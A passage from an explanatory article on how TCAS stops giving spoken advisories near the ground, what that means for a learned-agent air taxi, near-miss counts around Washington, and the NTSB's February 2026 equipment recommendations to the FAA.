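- Below 400 ft when descending, or 600 ft when climbing, it gives no spoken messages.

This is because a manoeuvre so close to the ground can be as dangerous as the traffic. From 278 ft, a standard descent of 1,500 ft per minute reaches the ground in about 11 seconds. The airline's guidance, adopted from the FAA, also barred pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic warning alone. In a presentation to its board, the NTSB (2026) reported that only one of five pilots it asked at the airline knew which height limit applied.

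An air taxi that used TCAS as the backup for a learned agent would lose that backup during every take-off and landing, when traffic around a busy landing site is likely to be densest. The agent would have to be safe on its own during those phases, or the aircraft would need a backup that works near the ground.

TCAS cannot detect drones or balloons without transponders, whatever their height. According to the Tupolev's manual, it can work out the distance and bearing of an aircraft whose transponder does not report altitude, but cannot advise how to avoid it. ACAS X can also use radar and cameras, according to Katz and colleagues.

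Routine records give some idea of how dangerous the airspace around Washington was, which a single collision cannot show. The NTSB found that aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024, according to *Intolerable Risk*, a post on the aviation safety blog Fear of Landing. In 85 of those passes, the aircraft were within 1,500 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically. There were 944,000 commercial arrivals and departures in the same period. A helicopter set off a TCAS resolution advisory at least once a month.

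### What the NTSB asked for

In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to change the equipment that aircraft must carry:

- Aircraft that fly where ADS-B broadcasts are compulsory should also receive them, with a cockpit display and an audible alert.
- New and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS should have the appropriate version of ACAS X.
- Helicopters in the busiest controlled airspace should carry ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft, once its standard is published.
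- Traffic warnings should include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending.

The NTSB also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue warnings and advisories at lower heights. These recommendations become requirements only if the FAA or Congress adopts them.

Requiring aircraft to receive ADS-B would help only with traffic that broadcasts it correctly. The NTSB therefore also asked the Army to check at least once a year that each aircraft's transponder is transmitting ADS-B with the right settings and address.
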